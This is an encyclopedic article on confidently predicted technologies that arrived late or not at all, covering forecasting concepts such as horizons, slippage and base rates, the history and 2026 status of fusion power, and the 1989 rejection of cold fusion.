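# Heralded technologies that failed to arrive when predicted

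## What does it mean for a predicted technology to fail to arrive?

A heralded technology is one that informed people publicly and confidently predicted would arrive, or would transform society, by a stated or implied date. Examples include fusion power, flying cars, supersonic airliners, thinking machines, molecular-scale factories and nuclear electricity "too cheap to meter". Physicists, engineers, company heads and government officials made these predictions, mostly in the decades after the Second World War. Some of the technologies arrived decades late, some arrived but changed little, and some have not arrived. Their history is relevant to how much people should trust confident forecasts about new technologies, including current forecasts about artificial intelligence.

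Whether a predicted technology failed to arrive depends first on what "arrive" means. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), a study that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned from the consultancy Bryce Space and Technology, illustrates a scoring rule with the prediction that flying cars will exist by 2010. Under that rule the prediction came true, because engineers had built flying cars by then. A prediction that flying cars would be commonplace by 2010 would have been false, and they are still not commonplace.

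The meaning of "flying car" is also unsettled. The Chinese company XPeng takes orders for a six-wheeled vehicle with a separate two-seat aircraft stowed inside. Lin (2026) reported in *Tesla is taking $250,000 deposits for a Roadster with SpaceX thrusters* that the car has leaped over a pickup truck and that the US Federal Aviation Administration says it is not an aircraft. Optimists and skeptics could disagree about whether either machine is a flying car.

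### Four stages of arrival

A technology can arrive in four stages: demonstration, when it works once; product, when people can buy it; adoption, when many people use it; and transformation, when it changes how society runs.

Fusion power is at the demonstration stage. Experimenters have released fusion energy in the laboratory, but nobody sells electricity from it. *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) plots the energy gain of successive experiments over time. In June 2026, the director of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a leading US fusion centre, was still discussing what it would take to bring the technology to scale, at an event in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026).

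Supersonic passenger flight reached the product stage, and from 1976 to 2003 anyone who could pay the fare could board Concorde. Flying cars are close to that stage. *Flying car CEO touts $1B in pre-orders* (Compton, 2026) reports that Alef Aeronautics, a Californian startup, has more than 3,600 pre-orders, though a pre-order doesn't guarantee that the product will exist. *PAL-V* (van der Ceelen, 2026) reports that the Dutch company PAL-V has European approval to start production and promises its first deliveries within a year and a half.

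Nuclear fission has reached the adoption stage. Reactors have supplied national grids for decades, though most of the world's electricity comes from other sources. Electricity slowly reached the transformation stage. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) retells the economic historian Paul David's account, in which electric motors did little to raise factory productivity for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison's first central generating station. Productivity rose once owners had redesigned whole factories around the production line and changed how they hired, trained and supervised workers.

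Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists, divide AI's development in much the same way, into invention (new methods), innovation (products), adoption (a person's or firm's decision to use one) and diffusion (the wider social process by which use spreads). Narayanan's slides of the same title give an example of each of the first three: large language models, then an AI code editor, then individuals who build simple apps with AI. The scheme exposes a weakness in counting users, the usual measure of adoption. In August 2024, 40 percent of US adults used generative AI, but that use came to only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. Those figures are old, but a count of users will still overstate how much people depend on a technology.

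The early stages are much easier to judge than the late ones, because a demonstration happens on a particular day while a transformation takes decades. People who write forecasting questions need an outcome that nobody can dispute, which pushes them towards narrow, early milestones. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about "human-machine intelligence parity", which depends on exam performance in mathematics, physics and computer science. Forecasters gave it a 95 percent chance by 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor object that parity in this sense reveals little about AI's effects on society. That seems right, and the same problem arises with flying cars. But this flaw in the question gives no reason to think the larger change is far off.

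### Four outcomes

A technology forecast can fail in four ways. The effect behind the technology may not have been real. People may still be waiting for the technology. It may have arrived late. Or it may have arrived but changed little.

*Invention and Innovation*, a 2023 book by the energy scholar Vaclav Smil, offers a different division that only partly overlaps with the previous one. Its chapter titles, as listed by the bookseller Hugendubel, name three groups: inventions "that turned from welcome to undesirable", inventions "that were to dominate" and do not, and inventions "that we keep waiting for".

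| Outcome | What happened | Example | Smil's group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuted | The effect was not real | Cold fusion | None |
| Still waiting | The date passed and nobody has built it or ruled it out | Fusion power plants | Keep waiting for |
| Late | It came well after the date | A computer that could beat the world chess champion | None |
| Arrived without transforming | People bought it, and the predicted change did not follow | Nuclear electricity, supersonic flight | Were to dominate |

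The table omits Smil's "undesirable" group, which consists of leaded gasoline, the pesticide DDT and the refrigerants known as chlorofluorocarbons. All three arrived, spread widely and did harm that led governments to restrict them. Their promoters were wrong about the consequences, but a forecast that motorists would buy leaded gasoline would have been correct.

The absence of a "late" group matters more. An author who lists failed inventions can only judge them as of the year of writing, and a technology that later succeeds drops off the list. For example, in 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1990 a critic could fairly have listed a computer chess champion among the things people keep waiting for, but in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov. At any given time, the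 "still waiting" row therefore includes both technologies that will arrive and technologies that never will, and the length of the wait alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

Whether a technology has arrived also depends on the stage that the forecaster had in mind. Flying cars exist, as some forecasts said they would, but the forecast that they would be common has not yet come true. Concorde flew well, but forecasters were wrong about how many people would fly in such aircraft. In *Exercising caution in the face of techno-optimism*, a review of the book, Rao writes that Smil acknowledges a related difficulty: historians may object to the phrase "failed technology" because success so often depends on social context and on being in the right place at the right time.

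### Terms for dates and odds

A forecast's horizon is the number of years between when it was made and the date it names. Mullins counted a forecast as a success if the event came early or late by no more than 30 percent of the horizon. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 would succeed if the event came between 1997 and 2003, and a thirty-year forecast could be off by nine years in either direction. Mullins also measured how many years early or late each event came. An event that never happened has no date to measure from, so any average of lateness leaves out the worst failures.

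Slippage is the movement of a technology's expected arrival date further into the future as time passes. If fusion is expected to be thirty years away in both 1970 and 2000, it has slipped one year per year. XPeng's flying car has slipped more slowly. In March 2025 the company aimed to begin mass production in 2026 (Lim, 2025, *Xpeng aiming to begin mass production*). By November 2026 it planned to start volume deliveries in mid-2027 (the Chinese news site 凤凰网, 2026, *小鹏“陆地航母”订单破7000台*). The comparison is rough because production and delivery are slightly different milestones, but the date moved back by between six and eighteen months over twenty months, so the expected wait still became shorter.

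A base rate is how often something happened in comparable past cases, and the reference class is the set of cases someone chose as comparable. That choice can change the base rate considerably. Thirty-seven percent of the technology forecasts that Mullins could check succeeded, compared with 16 percent of the forecasts based on expert opinion, nearly all of which came from one 1964 document. A new technology forecast from a panel of experts belongs to both classes, and the percentages alone don't determine which rate to start from.

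A status-quo forecast is a forecast that a predicted change will not happen by the date named, for instance that few people will commute by flying car in 2035. People rarely record such forecasts. Mullins found no forecast in the data set that predicted an event would not occur before a certain time, so the study can directly measure accuracy only for forecasts that something would happen.

A superforecaster is a person with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on questions that resolve within months or a few years, such as whether a ceasefire will hold until December. That record is evidence of good judgment, but it is weaker evidence that the person can forecast accurately thirty years ahead, because nobody has had the chance to build a comparable record over that span.

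Transformative AI, the last of the four stages, means AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution. The reported score of OpenAI's GPT-4 in the top tenth of people taking the bar exam was a demonstration, while a legal system reorganised around AI would be part of a transformation.

### Three claims that skeptics make

Skeptics of a heralded technology may claim that it will never arrive, that it will not arrive by the predicted date, or that it will not matter much. People often switch between these claims during an argument, but each needs different evidence. Someone who says "never" needs a reason why the technology cannot work, such as a flaw in the physics, because a missed deadline shows only that the deadline was wrong. Anyone can check the second claim on the predicted date. The third can be true even if the technology arrives on time, and nobody can check it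 until people have used the technology for years.

Narayanan and Kapoor show why the labels "not by then" and "never" should apply to claims rather than people. They say "not by then" about economic transformation by AI, which they compare to electricity and the internet and expect to take decades. They are closer to "never" on superintelligence, because they regard the idea in its usual form as incoherent. Rapid economic change in the next few years would be strong evidence against the first claim but largely would not affect the second.

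### Two traps in old predictions

The first problem is selection bias. Writers remember and repeat the forecasts that failed absurdly or came true uncannily. A list of either kind leaves out the ordinary forecasts, so it cannot provide a base rate. Fusion, flying cars and Concorde are also a biased sample, because people know them for having disappointed. Studying them can explain how forecasts go wrong but cannot establish how often they do.

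Mullins tried to limit the problem by taking as many forecasts as possible, memorable or not, from each of sixteen documents, and collected 769. Some selection remained, because Open Philanthropy had picked the documents partly for their analytical rigor, and the analysts could establish what happened for only 435 of the forecasts.

The second trap is that many famous predictions are made up, or have lost the context that gave them their meaning. The best-known example in computing is a remark that Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, supposedly made in 1943: "I think there is a world market for maybe five computers." A blog post from the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business lists it as fact among other bad predictions. Fred Shapiro, the editor of the *Yale Book of Quotations*, looked for its origin and reported in *Our Daily Bleg* that he found no record of it earlier than a 1981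 book of mistaken predictions. An IEEE Computer Society biography of Watson calls the line "probably apocryphal".

IBM gives its own explanation of the famous line in a company history document preserved on the site Ardent Tool. At the stockholders' meeting of April 28, 1953, Watson's son, Thomas Watson Jr., described a sales trip for a single machine, the IBM 701, which rented for at least $12,000 a month. The company had shown its plans to some twenty likely customers, expecting five orders, and received eighteen. IBM has an interest in clearing its founder's name, and the link between this speech and the line is the company's guess. If the guess is right, a report that demand had exceeded expectations was later retold as evidence that Watson saw no demand.

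Other quotations like the Watson line are also doubtful. *A fine job of debunking bogus quotes* (Bott, 2005) reports that Kevin Maney, a journalist who wrote a book about Watson, checked about half a dozen such quotations from the technology industry and found only one genuine. The list on the Darden blog also includes Bill Gates's supposed remark that 640K of memory ought to be enough for anybody, which Shapiro considers "undoubtedly apocryphal".

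Later readers can misunderstand even a genuine forecast. Mullins's analysts found a 1964 forecast that soldiers would have a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984, even though the bazooka had been in service since 1942. They concluded that they had probably misunderstood the forecasters. To keep their readings consistent, they wrote a lexicon that defined "soon" as one to five years, and they did not count a statement that something "may" happen as a forecast.

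Experts did sometimes underestimate computers. *Three digital computers* (Landau, 2008) transcribes a 1969 lecture by Lord Bowden, who had joined the British computer maker Ferranti in 1950. Bowden recalled that Douglas Hartree, then among the people in Britain most experienced with calculating machines, had told him that three computers could do all the calculations the country would ever need. This is one man's memory from almost two decades later, but Bowden added that Hartree used to tell the story against himself. IBM made a similar, documented error. According to the Computer History Museum, the company originally forecast sales of fifty for its 650 computer but built nearly 2,000.

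## Why has fusion power been decades away since the 1950s?

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy, as happens in the sun. Since the mid-1950s, physicists have forecast fusion power stations, usually two to five decades ahead. Building one requires solving several separate problems at once, but progress on a single problem repeatedly encouraged forecasts that depended on solving them all.

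### What a fusion plant has to do

Atomic nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, so they fuse only when they collide at very high speed. The fuel must therefore be very hot. The easiest fuel to use is a mix of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Windridge (2018), a plasma physicist and consultant to a fusion company, gives the required temperature as about 150 million °C. At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, a gas whose atoms have lost their electrons. Most machines use magnetic fields to hold the plasma away from the walls, and the best-performing design is the tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber wrapped in magnetic coils.

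Each deuterium-tritium reaction produces a helium nucleus, which carries a fifth of the energy, and a neutron, which carries the rest. The neutron flies out of the plasma, while the helium nucleus stays and heats the surrounding fuel. If that heating replaces the heat that leaks away, the plasma keeps itself hot, a condition physicists call ignition.

Whether a plasma ignites depends on its density *n*, its temperature *T* and its confinement time *τ*, which is roughly how long it would take to cool if all heating stopped. Two nuclei have to meet, so the helium heating grows with *n*², and near the working temperature it also grows with roughly *T*². Heat leaks out at a rate proportional to *nT*/*τ*. For ignition, *n*²*T*² must therefore exceed some constant times *nT*/*τ*. Dividing both sides by *nT* leaves a simple condition:

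*nTτ* > constant

Physicists call *nTτ*, the product of density, temperature and energy confinement time, the triple product. A magnetic machine at 150 million °C, with some 250,000 times fewer particles per cubic metre than air, has to hold its heat for just over two seconds. Laser machines instead crush a fuel pellet to far more than the density of lead for less than a billionth of a second.

Between the late 1960s and the late 1990s, experimenters raised the triple product by a factor of about 10,000. In 1997 the Joint European Torus (JET), a tokamak in England, reached an energy gain (Q) of 0.64, meaning the plasma released 64 percent as much fusion power as the heating systems put in. No magnetic machine has yet reached breakeven, Q = 1.

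A power plant needs far more than breakeven. Suppose a plant produced 500 megawatts (MW) of fusion heat from 50 MW of heating, a gain of 10. If its turbines turned 40 percent of that heat into electricity, they would generate 200 MW. If the heating equipment were also 40 percent efficient, it would draw 125 MW to deliver its 50 MW. The remaining 75 MW would have to run the magnets, refrigerators and pumps before the owner could sell any. Designers therefore usually aim for a gain above 10.

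The plant must also make its own tritium, which is radioactive, decays by half in about twelve years and barely exists in nature. Producing 1,000 MW of fusion power for a year would burn roughly 55 kilograms, more than the world's civilian stock. Neutrons can make tritium by striking lithium, but each fusion reaction consumes one tritium nucleus and releases only one neutron, and some neutrons miss the lithium. Engineers plan to line the chamber with lithium and materials that release extra neutrons. Nobody has yet run a fusion machine that makes all its own tritium.

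Those same neutrons knock atoms in the chamber wall out of place and make the metal brittle and radioactive. No existing facility produces enough neutrons of the right energy to test how a wall would hold up over years of service. A plant that overcame these problems would still have to sell electricity at a competitive price. Its fuel would cost little, but the plant would be expensive to build, and it would earn nothing while robots replaced its damaged parts.

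JET's 1997 record provided almost no information about these later problems, because the machine's high-power pulses lasted only seconds, its operators brought in tritium from outside, and its walls absorbed only a tiny fraction of the neutrons that a power plant's would.

### Predictions from 1955 to 1988

Homi Bhabha, the physicist who led India's atomic energy programme, predicted in August 1955 that scientists would find a way to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. He was presiding over a United Nations conference in Geneva on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. His prediction sounded reasonable because physicists had discovered fission in 1938 and had a reactor running four years later, and the United States had tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952.

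Bhabha said the discovery he predicted would solve the world's energy problem, so he clearly meant a usable power source, and none existed by 1975. Taken literally, his prediction came true early, because a Los Alamos machine called Scylla produced a small amount of thermonuclear fusion in 1958.

In January 1958, Britain seemed to be ahead of schedule on fusion power. Harwell, the country's atomic research centre, had detected neutrons coming from a large ring-shaped machine called ZETA. Its director, John Cockcroft, told reporters he was 90 percent certain that the neutrons came from thermonuclear fusion, and newspapers around the world announced a breakthrough. Harwell physicists then found that the neutrons' energies varied with direction, which should not happen if heat throughout the plasma is causing the fusion. The fusion reactions were real, but they occurred because instabilities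 in the plasma had accelerated a small number of nuclei into the rest, a process that could not lead to a power plant. Harwell withdrew its claim that May.

By the late 1960s, forecasters were adding a development period to their estimates. Temming's *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn't delivered clean energy* reprints a February 1968 report in which David Rose, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said that full-scale development could begin within five years. Fusion might then take another 20 to 30 years to reach the power grid, which meant about 2003 at the latest. Rose made this forecast before the field had settled on a type of machine. Six months later, Soviet physicists presented the tokamak results that led most other countries to change their designs.

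The most careful early forecast came in 1976 from the US Energy Research and Development Administration. Its planners estimated when a demonstration power plant would be ready under five different budgets. They expected one in 1990 under the largest budget, and in 1993, 1998 and 2005 under the next three. Under the smallest, which held spending roughly level, the plant might never be built. In 1980 Congress passed a law that set the turn of the century as the target, but it never provided the money planned in the law.

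Windridge recalls that in 1988 Paul Thomas of JET and Mike Key of Britain's Rutherford Appleton Laboratory said the next generation of experiments should be able to demonstrate ignition. Thirty years later, Thomas told Windridge that most of those next steps had either "come to nothing" or were "substantially delayed".

In *Fusion power's future*, Turchi (2022) suggests a rule for the whole history of fusion forecasts, based on 60 years of listening to briefings. When the research programmes were 10 years old, the reactor was said to be 10 years away, and when they were 30 years old, it was said to be 30 years away. The expected date therefore slips two years for every year that passes. The forecasts above don't fit this rule very well, since Bhabha predicted 20 years when the research had barely begun. Turchi also points out that people used to tell the same joke about electric rocket engines,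 which now propel hundreds of spacecraft. Engineers could build and test those engines quickly and often, whereas a fusion experiment can take decades to build, so its designers get few chances to learn from mistakes.

### Did the money never come?

Fusion researchers often explain the delay by saying that governments never paid for the programme the forecasts assumed. Paz-Soldan, who directs Columbia University's fusion research centre, writes in *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away* that for much of its history the field "was funded at a sub-critical level". Paz-Soldan describes funding that surged after the 1970s oil crisis, collapsed when oil prices fell in the late 1980s, and then stagnated for twenty years.

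The 1976 plan supports this defence. From the mid-1980s onwards, US spending ran below even the smallest of the plan's five budgets, and no demonstration plant appeared, as the planners had warned. They stated the funding condition in advance, so it can't be an excuse invented afterwards. But the United States never tried the larger budgets, so nobody knows whether the 1990 or 2005 dates were realistic. Bhabha and Rose attached no such condition in the forecasts that people remember, so they were also implicitly predicting that someone would pay for the work.

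Even fusion projects that got their money have fallen short or run late. When Britain cut its fusion budget by a quarter in 1988, it protected JET's share, but JET never broke even. ITER, the international tokamak under construction in southern France, will cost about €22 billion. ITER (2024) blamed its latest delay on the pandemic, parts that were harder to make than expected, quality problems and planning that "proved to be too optimistic". It did not list a shortage of money among the causes.

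The National Ignition Facility (NIF), the laser at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, is an even clearer case, because the US government paid for it and engineers finished it in 2009. It fires 192 beams into a small metal cylinder, which gives off X-rays that crush a fuel pellet the size of a peppercorn. The laboratory planned to reach ignition by 2012, and its computer simulations suggested that it would, but it missed that date. Windridge reported that NIF's fusion output in 2018 was still less than a thirtieth of what ignition required.

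On 5 December 2022, NIF's lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules to the target and the fuel released 3.15, a gain of about 1.5. This result came ten years late, even though NIF had its funding. Output had risen more than thirtyfold in about four years, which would have surprised anyone extrapolating from the 2018 results. Near ignition, helium produced by fusion heats the fuel and causes more fusion, so a small improvement in the pellet or the laser can multiply the output. In April 2025, a shot released 8.6 megajoules from 2.08, a gain of just over 4.

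NIF's gain compares the fusion energy only with the energy of the laser light that reaches the target. The lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid for the 2022 shot, so the fusion energy was about 1 percent of the electricity used. The comparison is somewhat harsh, because the laboratory built NIF mainly to study nuclear weapons, with lasers that are much less efficient than newer ones. But a laser power plant would also have to fire several times a second, whereas NIF needs hours between shots.

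Lack of funding probably explains much of why nobody built a demonstration plant by 2000, but not why well-funded machines missed their own targets, though Windridge blames weak political will for long delays to both NIF and ITER. Thomas says people underestimated both the scale of the work and the difficulty of paying for it. That seems the most plausible account, though Windridge, Thomas and Paz-Soldan all work in a field that would benefit from larger budgets.

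### Is fusion still always 30 years away?

In *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023) tested the old joke that fusion is always decades away. They collected 45 publications from between 1985 and 2022 that estimated how far off fusion was, and separated estimates for a demonstration plant, the first to feed the grid, from those for the first commercial plant. Straight lines fitted to the estimates show the expected wait shrinking by 2.5 years per decade for a demonstration plant and by 4.3 years per decade for a commercial one. (One sentence in the paper swaps these two figures, but the regression table and the rest of the text agree with the figures given here.) Takeda and colleagues conclude that the joke is technically wrong.

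The expected date can slip even as the wait shrinks, because the date is the current year plus the wait. Suppose that in 1990 experts expected a demonstration plant in 30 years, in 2020. Ten years later the wait has shrunk by 2.5 years, to 27.5, so they now expect the plant in mid-2027, 7.5 years later than before. For a commercial plant, the same calculation gives a slip of 5.7 years per decade. If the two fitted lines continued, the wait would reach zero in about 2105 for a demonstration plant and about 2100 for a commercial one. A commercial plant should not come before a demonstration plant, so the lines are unreliable when extrapolated very far.

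Both trends may be flat. If they were, random scatter would still produce a slope at least this steep about one time in five for the demonstration plant (p ≈ 0.21) and one time in six for the commercial one (p ≈ 0.17), so neither trend is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level.

Takeda and colleagues put more weight on curves, which fit better and are significant. On these, the expected wait for a demonstration plant rose to a peak of 29.2 years in 2006 and then fell, while the wait for a commercial plant peaked at 53 years in 2001. They give the wait for a demonstration plant at four points, and adding each wait to its year shows how the date moved:

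| Year | Expected wait (years) | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 19.3 | 2012 |
| 2003 | 28.3 | 2031 |
| 2013 | 27.8 | 2041 |
| 2023 | 17.8 | 2041 |

The predicted date slipped by 19 years in the first decade, by almost 10 in the second and not at all in the third. This is the study's best evidence that something has changed, and it is much more encouraging than the straight line.

At least twelve of the 49 estimates in the data repeat the joke rather than make a forecast, and eleven of those are among the 26 estimates for a commercial plant. One comes from a book written to dispel the notion that fusion is always 50 years away, which the study counts as a forecast of 50 years. Another comes from a chapter that Takeda co-wrote. Takeda and colleagues defend counting such repetitions by arguing that writers who repeat a number probably share the sentiment behind it.

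In the joke entries from 1996 to 2011, fusion is always 50 years away. In 2014 and 2015 it is 40, and from 2018 to 2020 it is 30, so some of the recovery in confidence about commercial plants is only a change in the joke's wording. The demonstration estimates include just one such entry and are more trustworthy, but they are still flawed. The study bases the shortest, eight years, on a 2022 statement that most fusion companies expected no power on any grid until the 2030s "at the earliest", treating a lower limit as a prediction.

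### Where the main projects stood in late 2026

Current target dates for fusion electricity vary widely. Helion, an American startup, aims for full power from its first plant by the end of 2030, while World Nuclear News' *China sets out fusion progress, collaboration opportunities* (2026) reports that China aims for commercial use by 2050. The table lists some of the dates that three leading projects announced and where each project stood at the end of 2026.

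| Project | Milestone | Earlier date | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITER | First operation | 2025 (set in 2016) | 2034, with a more complete machine |
| ITER | Deuterium-tritium operation | 2035 (set in 2016) | 2039 |
| Commonwealth Fusion Systems | SPARC passes breakeven | 2025 (set in 2021) | SPARC has not started |
| Helion | Polaris produces net electricity | 2024 (set in 2021) | Company has replaced the goal with a weaker one |
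| Helion | Orion power plant | Electricity by 2028 (set in 2023) | Full power by end of 2030 |

How far ITER has slipped depends on the milestone. Between the 2016 and 2024 schedules, the date for first operation moved back nine years, so it was further away in 2024 than it had been in 2016. The date for using deuterium-tritium fuel moved back only four years. ITER argues that the start planned for 2025 would have been a brief, low-energy test with little scientific value, and that it will now begin with more of the machine in place. That is a fair reason to measure the delay by the fuel date, but it also means that for years the project's best-known date was for an unimportant test.

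Construction has gone better since then. In November 2026 workers installed the seventh of the ring's nine sections, and Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) puts the project about six months ahead of the 2024 schedule. The crew still has to weld the sections into one sealed chamber. ITER's goal is a gain of at least 10 in 400-second pulses, but it will not generate electricity. Any power plant that waits for its results will come well after 2039.

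Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a Massachusetts company, hopes to reach breakeven sooner with SPARC, a smaller tokamak with stronger magnets made from newer superconductors. Physicists considered compact, high-field machines in the 1980s but judged them riskier than large ones. The company has raised about $4 billion (Commonwealth Fusion Systems, 2026), so a lack of money is unlikely to be its main problem. Shankland (2026) writes in *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*, a post on the company's blog, that SPARC will start "in coming months", which makes it at least a year late for breakeven.

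Shankland is optimistic because outside experts mainly doubted whether the company could build the magnets, and it has now tested thirteen of them. SPARC is designed for a gain above 10, so it could fall far short of that and still break even. Shankland also expects breakeven to prove that the company has the core physics and engineering for its planned power plant, ARC. That claim is too strong, because breakeven would leave tritium breeding and long-term neutron damage untested. According to August (2026), in *Less Than 10 Years?*, the company has already applied for a grid connection in the 2030s.

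Helion, which made the boldest promises, plans to draw electricity directly from the expanding plasma instead of boiling water to drive a turbine. In *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, Neuhauser (2026) found that the company had removed from its website the prediction that its first power plant, Orion, would produce electricity by 2028. The site now says that Orion will "begin initial operations" that year, without defining the phrase. Heatmap News' *What the CEO of America’s Second-Richest Fusion Company Wants* (2026) gives the end of 2030 as the new date for full power. Helion has also weakened the goal for its prototype, Polaris. The goal was "net electricity", meaning more than the machine consumes, but is now "demonstrating electricity from fusion", which requires only that some fusion energy becomes electricity. The company said the industry had never defined "net electricity"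 well, but Neuhauser notes that developers commonly use the term.

Two physicists doubt that Helion's approach can work. Timothée Nicolas calculated that a machine like Polaris probably wouldn't release enough fusion energy to cover its losses, and told Neuhauser that Helion's assumptions seem "wrong by orders of magnitude". Helion's design also requires the fuel nuclei to stay much hotter than the electrons around them, which Karl Lackner found probably isn't possible in a power plant. Helion replies that it can recover energy far more efficiently than older estimates suggest, and before the nuclei cool. Nicolas admits to being on the pessimistic side about every fusion company, and the dispute is hard for outsiders to settle because Helion publishes less about its research than its competitors do. If the two physicists are right, more time or money would not make Helion's design work.

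## How was cold fusion rejected within months of its announcement?

On 23 March 1989 two chemists, Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons, announced at the University of Utah that they had achieved nuclear fusion at room temperature in a jar of water. In its press release, the university promised that the discovery would be "relatively easy to make into a usable technology for generating heat and power". Mainstream fusion researchers, who had to heat their fuel to over a hundred million degrees, could make no such promise. By the summer most physicists had rejected the claim, and in November a US government panel advised against any special programme to study it. Conventional fusion power stations are late, but cold fusion failed because the effect behind it was almost certainly not real.

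### The announcement and the first tests

Fleischmann and Pons put a palladium electrode and a platinum electrode into heavy water, in which deuterium replaces ordinary hydrogen. An electric current split the water, and the palladium absorbed deuterium. They believed that the metal packed the deuterium nuclei closely enough for them to fuse. Their main evidence was heat. In a paper of 10 April, they reported that nine cells had given off between 5 and 111 percent more power than they could account for, in some cases for more than 120 hours.

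Two German scientists, Friedrich Paneth and Kurt Peters, had made a similar claim in the late 1920s. They reported that hydrogen had turned into helium inside palladium, but later acknowledged that the helium had come from the air.

The equipment was so simple that scientists around the world began copying it within hours. The Energy Research Advisory Board's *Cold Fusion Research* (1989), the government panel's report, includes a chronology of what followed. On 11 April a group at Texas A&M University announced it had confirmed the excess heat, and soon a second group there and one at Stanford also reported heat. The first Texas group retracted its result in June, when members of the panel visited.

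Three laboratories that tested the claim detected no excess heat, neutrons or tritium. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran its test for more than 200 hours, the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) used five cells, and Harwell, the British laboratory that had withdrawn its own fusion claim in 1958, ran eleven cells for up to 33 days.

The Caltech scientists Nathan Lewis and Steven Koonin attacked the claim at a meeting of the American Physical Society on 1 May. Their colleague David Goodstein later wrote that the session had effectively ended the matter five weeks after it began. Messinger, Metzler and Price (2026), in *Gatekeeping*, a history sympathetic to cold fusion, call that view "a little Caltech-centric", because workshops attended by both sides continued into October. By November the panel could list five groups that had published papers reporting excess heat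 and thirteen whose papers reported none.

### One watt and a trillion neutrons

Counting successful and failed replications could not settle the question, since an erratic effect might appear in some laboratories and not in others. Nuclear physics provided a much stronger test. Two deuterium nuclei can fuse in three ways. The energies below are in millions of electronvolts (MeV).

| Products | Energy released (MeV) | How often |
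|---|---|---|
| Helium-3 and a neutron | 3.27 | About half the time |
| Tritium and a proton | 4.03 | About half the time |
| Helium-4 and a gamma ray | 23.85 | About once in ten million |

An average reaction therefore releases about 3.65 MeV, or 5.8 × 10⁻¹³ joules. One watt is one joule per second, so a cell producing one watt by fusion needs

1 ÷ (5.8 × 10⁻¹³) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹² reactions per second

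About half of these fusion reactions release a neutron, producing nearly a trillion neutrons every second. Neutrons pass easily through glass and metal. One metre from the cell, about seven million would cross each square centimetre every second, and an unshielded person there would absorb a fatal dose within a working day. Fleischmann and Pons had run their cells for days, but nobody in the laboratory received such a dose.

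Pons and Fleischmann's own figures undermined the case for fusion, because the neutrons they claimed to have detected were a billion times too few to explain the heat. Other University of Utah scientists later monitored several working cells in Pons's laboratory for 67 hours. They found no neutrons above the natural background and estimated that any cell emitted at most about one per second. This result is weaker evidence against fusion if none of the cells was producing excess heat at the time.

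Defenders of the claim suggested that fusion inside a metal might favour one of the other two outcomes. If every reaction produced tritium, none would release neutrons directly, but the fast-moving tritium nuclei would strike nearby deuterium and still release about 100 million neutrons per second for each watt. If every reaction produced helium-4, the cells should have emitted intense gamma rays. Some theorists proposed that the metal absorbed this energy as vibration, but helium should still have built up in the palladium. Caltech and Harwell looked for helium in used electrodes and found none, although their methods could detect an amount several thousand times smaller than one watt of fusion would leave in an hour.

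The basic idea that palladium squeezes deuterium together was also wrong. Deuterium nuclei sit about 0.17 nanometres apart in palladium, compared with 0.074 in ordinary deuterium gas, which doesn't fuse. The panel calculated that even at the closer spacing, a mass of deuterium as large as the sun would produce one fusion per year.

Nuclei can fuse without great heat if something brings them close enough. A muon, a particle like an electron but 207 times heavier, can do this. Quanta Magazine's *Is There Anything Left in the Dream of Cold Fusion?* (2026) describes a thriving research field built on exotic atoms containing muons. Making the muons takes more energy than the fusion returns, so this method can't supply a power plant either.

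### Errors in the heat and the gamma rays

One source of error that could explain the excess heat without fusion was the gas that bubbled out of the cells. Splitting water takes energy, which the deuterium and oxygen carry away if they escape. Experimenters therefore subtracted 1.53 volts times the current from the electrical power they supplied, and treated any heat above the remainder as excess.

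A cell that draws 1 ampere at 5 volts uses 5 watts. About 1.5 watts should leave as chemical energy in the gas and 3.5 watts as heat. If a third of the gas recombines into water before it escapes, it releases an extra 0.5 watts inside the cell, which the experimenter records as excess heat equal to 10 percent of the input. In the original Utah paper, only two of the nine cells showed more excess power than full recombination could supply, and only slightly more. Some groups measured the escaping gas to rule out recombination, but others did not. Most groups that used sealed cells, where all the gas recombines and no correction is needed, found no excess heat.

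Calibration was another weak point. Most groups that reported heat calculated it from the temperature difference between the cell and the surrounding water bath. They switched on a small heater of known power, measured the temperature rise, and used the ratio of power to temperature rise to convert temperature differences into power. That ratio changes as the cell gets hotter, which exaggerates the heat, and the panel judged that an error of a few percent "would invalidate nearly all reports of excess heat". The panel found such flaws in every positive report it could study in detail. It never saw a cell on its visits that was supposedly producing excess heat at the time.

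This explanation did not fit a few reports of sudden bursts that warmed a cell by tens of degrees, far more than a calibration error could produce. The panel never received a written account of such a burst and left the reports unexplained. One laboratory that had reported large bursts saw no more after it switched to sealed cells and better instruments.

The evidence for neutrons was easier to dismiss. Water around a cell gives off a 2.2 MeV gamma ray when it captures a neutron, and Fleischmann and Pons published a peak that they attributed to these gamma rays. Physicists at MIT pointed out that the peak was narrower than that type of detector can produce and that the energy scale was inconsistent. When the MIT group recorded gamma rays from a real neutron source in water, they also saw peaks from natural radioactivity, which made it possible to check the scale. After several exchanges in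 print, the panel concluded that the Utah peak was an artefact of the apparatus. Messinger and colleagues agree that the two chemists "did blunder" here.

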